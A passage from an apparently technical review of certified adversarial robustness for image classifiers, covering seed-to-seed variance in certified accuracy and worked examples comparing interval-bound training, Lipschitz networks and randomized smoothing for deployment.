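The radii also magnify the differences on MNIST. Between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, mean certified accuracy falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in ε, so a spread of 29 points corresponds to a shift of only about 0.001 in the radius at which a network's certificates begin to fail. Le and Cao report no accuracy under attack, so the seeds may have changed how easy the networks were to verify more than how robust they were. Stopping at a fixed accuracy may also have given the networks different amounts of training.

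Small gains still warrant caution. Kaulen and colleagues count a difference as significant if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw between seeds. But if two equally good methods each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and are each run once, their results will differ by more than 0.5 points almost half the time. Over three seeds at 2/255, MTL-IBP averaged 64.00% certified accuracy and SABR 63.62%, a difference too small to show which is better.

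Mao and colleagues note that earlier papers reported only the best of three seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points across seeds, this raises the reported result by about 0.3 points on average, as much as some of the claimed improvements.

Certified accuracy varies between training seeds, so a builder cannot assume that a newly trained network will match a published figure, and has to measure it again after every retraining. The standard error of that measurement can be up to five percentage points with 100 test images and up to 1.6 with 1,000. Variation between seeds does not invalidate a deployed network's certificates, because each one is a proof about that network's actual weights.

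Le and Cao object to choosing the best seed because its advantage may not carry over to other images. They split the 100 images into halves and compared each network's results on the two. On MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.97, so networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On the frost pictures, it fell as low as 0.31, but with only ten networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. A builder can reasonably train several networks and keep the best, as long as the final figure is measured on fresh images.

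### Choosing a route

The choice of approach should start with the norm, which depends on the changes the system must withstand. For ℓ∞, the usual choice is training with bounds, and the best version depends on the time available for each check. For small ℓ2 radii on small images, a Lipschitz network has the fastest check and high certified accuracy. Smoothing does better at larger ℓ2 radii and on large images, if the system can run thousands of passes through the network for each input.

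For example, a camera on a production line sorts parts into ten types from small colour pictures. Every pixel may change by up to 2/255, the system has 10 milliseconds per picture, and uncertified parts go to a manual station. The time limit rules out smoothing and complete verification, leaving only the fast checks. If the task is as hard as CIFAR-10, the MTL-IBP network labels 788 of 1,000 parts correctly, but IBP certifies only 6 of those labels. The network trained with IBP labels 675 correctly and IBP certifies 542 of those, so it is the better choice despite its lower clean accuracy.

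Up to 458 parts per thousand would then go to the manual station. If the station can handle only 400, the builder could allow more time and use a complete verifier, with which MTL-IBP certifies 644 per thousand but takes 27 seconds per picture on average. If the station can handle only 200, neither option is good enough, and the builder has to accept a smaller radius or make the task easier, for example with better lighting and fewer types of part. On a task as easy as MNIST at ε = 0.1, fewer than 2% of the parts would need manual sorting under complete verification. The builder should also test changes in lighting separately, because certified training helped MNIST networks with most of the 15 corruptions that Mao and colleagues tried, but not with changes in brightness.

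An archive might classify 1,000 photographs each night, require an ℓ2 radius of 1, and send uncertified photographs to reviewers. If it has 12 hours, one graphics card can spend 43 seconds on each photograph. If the task is as hard as ImageNet, LipNeXt would certify about 224 correct labels, and smoothing with diffusion denoising about 543. Smoothing would therefore leave at most 457 photographs for the reviewers instead of 776. At 110 seconds per certificate, smoothing needs three cards, plus more for the denoiser, though stopping early on clear cases would save much of that time. An error probability of 0.001 per photograph would allow up to one false certificate per night on average, and a probability of one in a million would allow up to about one every three years.

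If the archive had to answer each upload within a tenth of a second, smoothing would be too slow. LipNeXt would be the only realistic choice of the two, and most photographs would go to a reviewer.

### Where useful certificates are still out of reach

No method in the results table certifies 40% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ∞ 8/255. Combining networks would have limited benefit because they tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues trained six networks with different methods, and 5,206 of the 10,000 test images had no certificate from any of them. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 766.

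Larger photographs are even harder to certify. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 12.2 to contain an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, and diffusion denoising certifies only 13.1% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 3. The largest images in the benchmarks of Kaulen and colleagues and Mao and colleagues come from TinyImageNet, with a radius of 1/255.

Large attention-based networks lack useful deterministic certificates. Even on the small vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition, the winning tool left more than a third of the problems unsolved. LipNeXt reached two billion parameters, but it doesn't use attention, and Hu and colleagues left training on large collections of images and text for future work. Smoothing can certify a large transformer, though mainly in the ℓ2 norm, and each certificate takes thousands of passes through the network.
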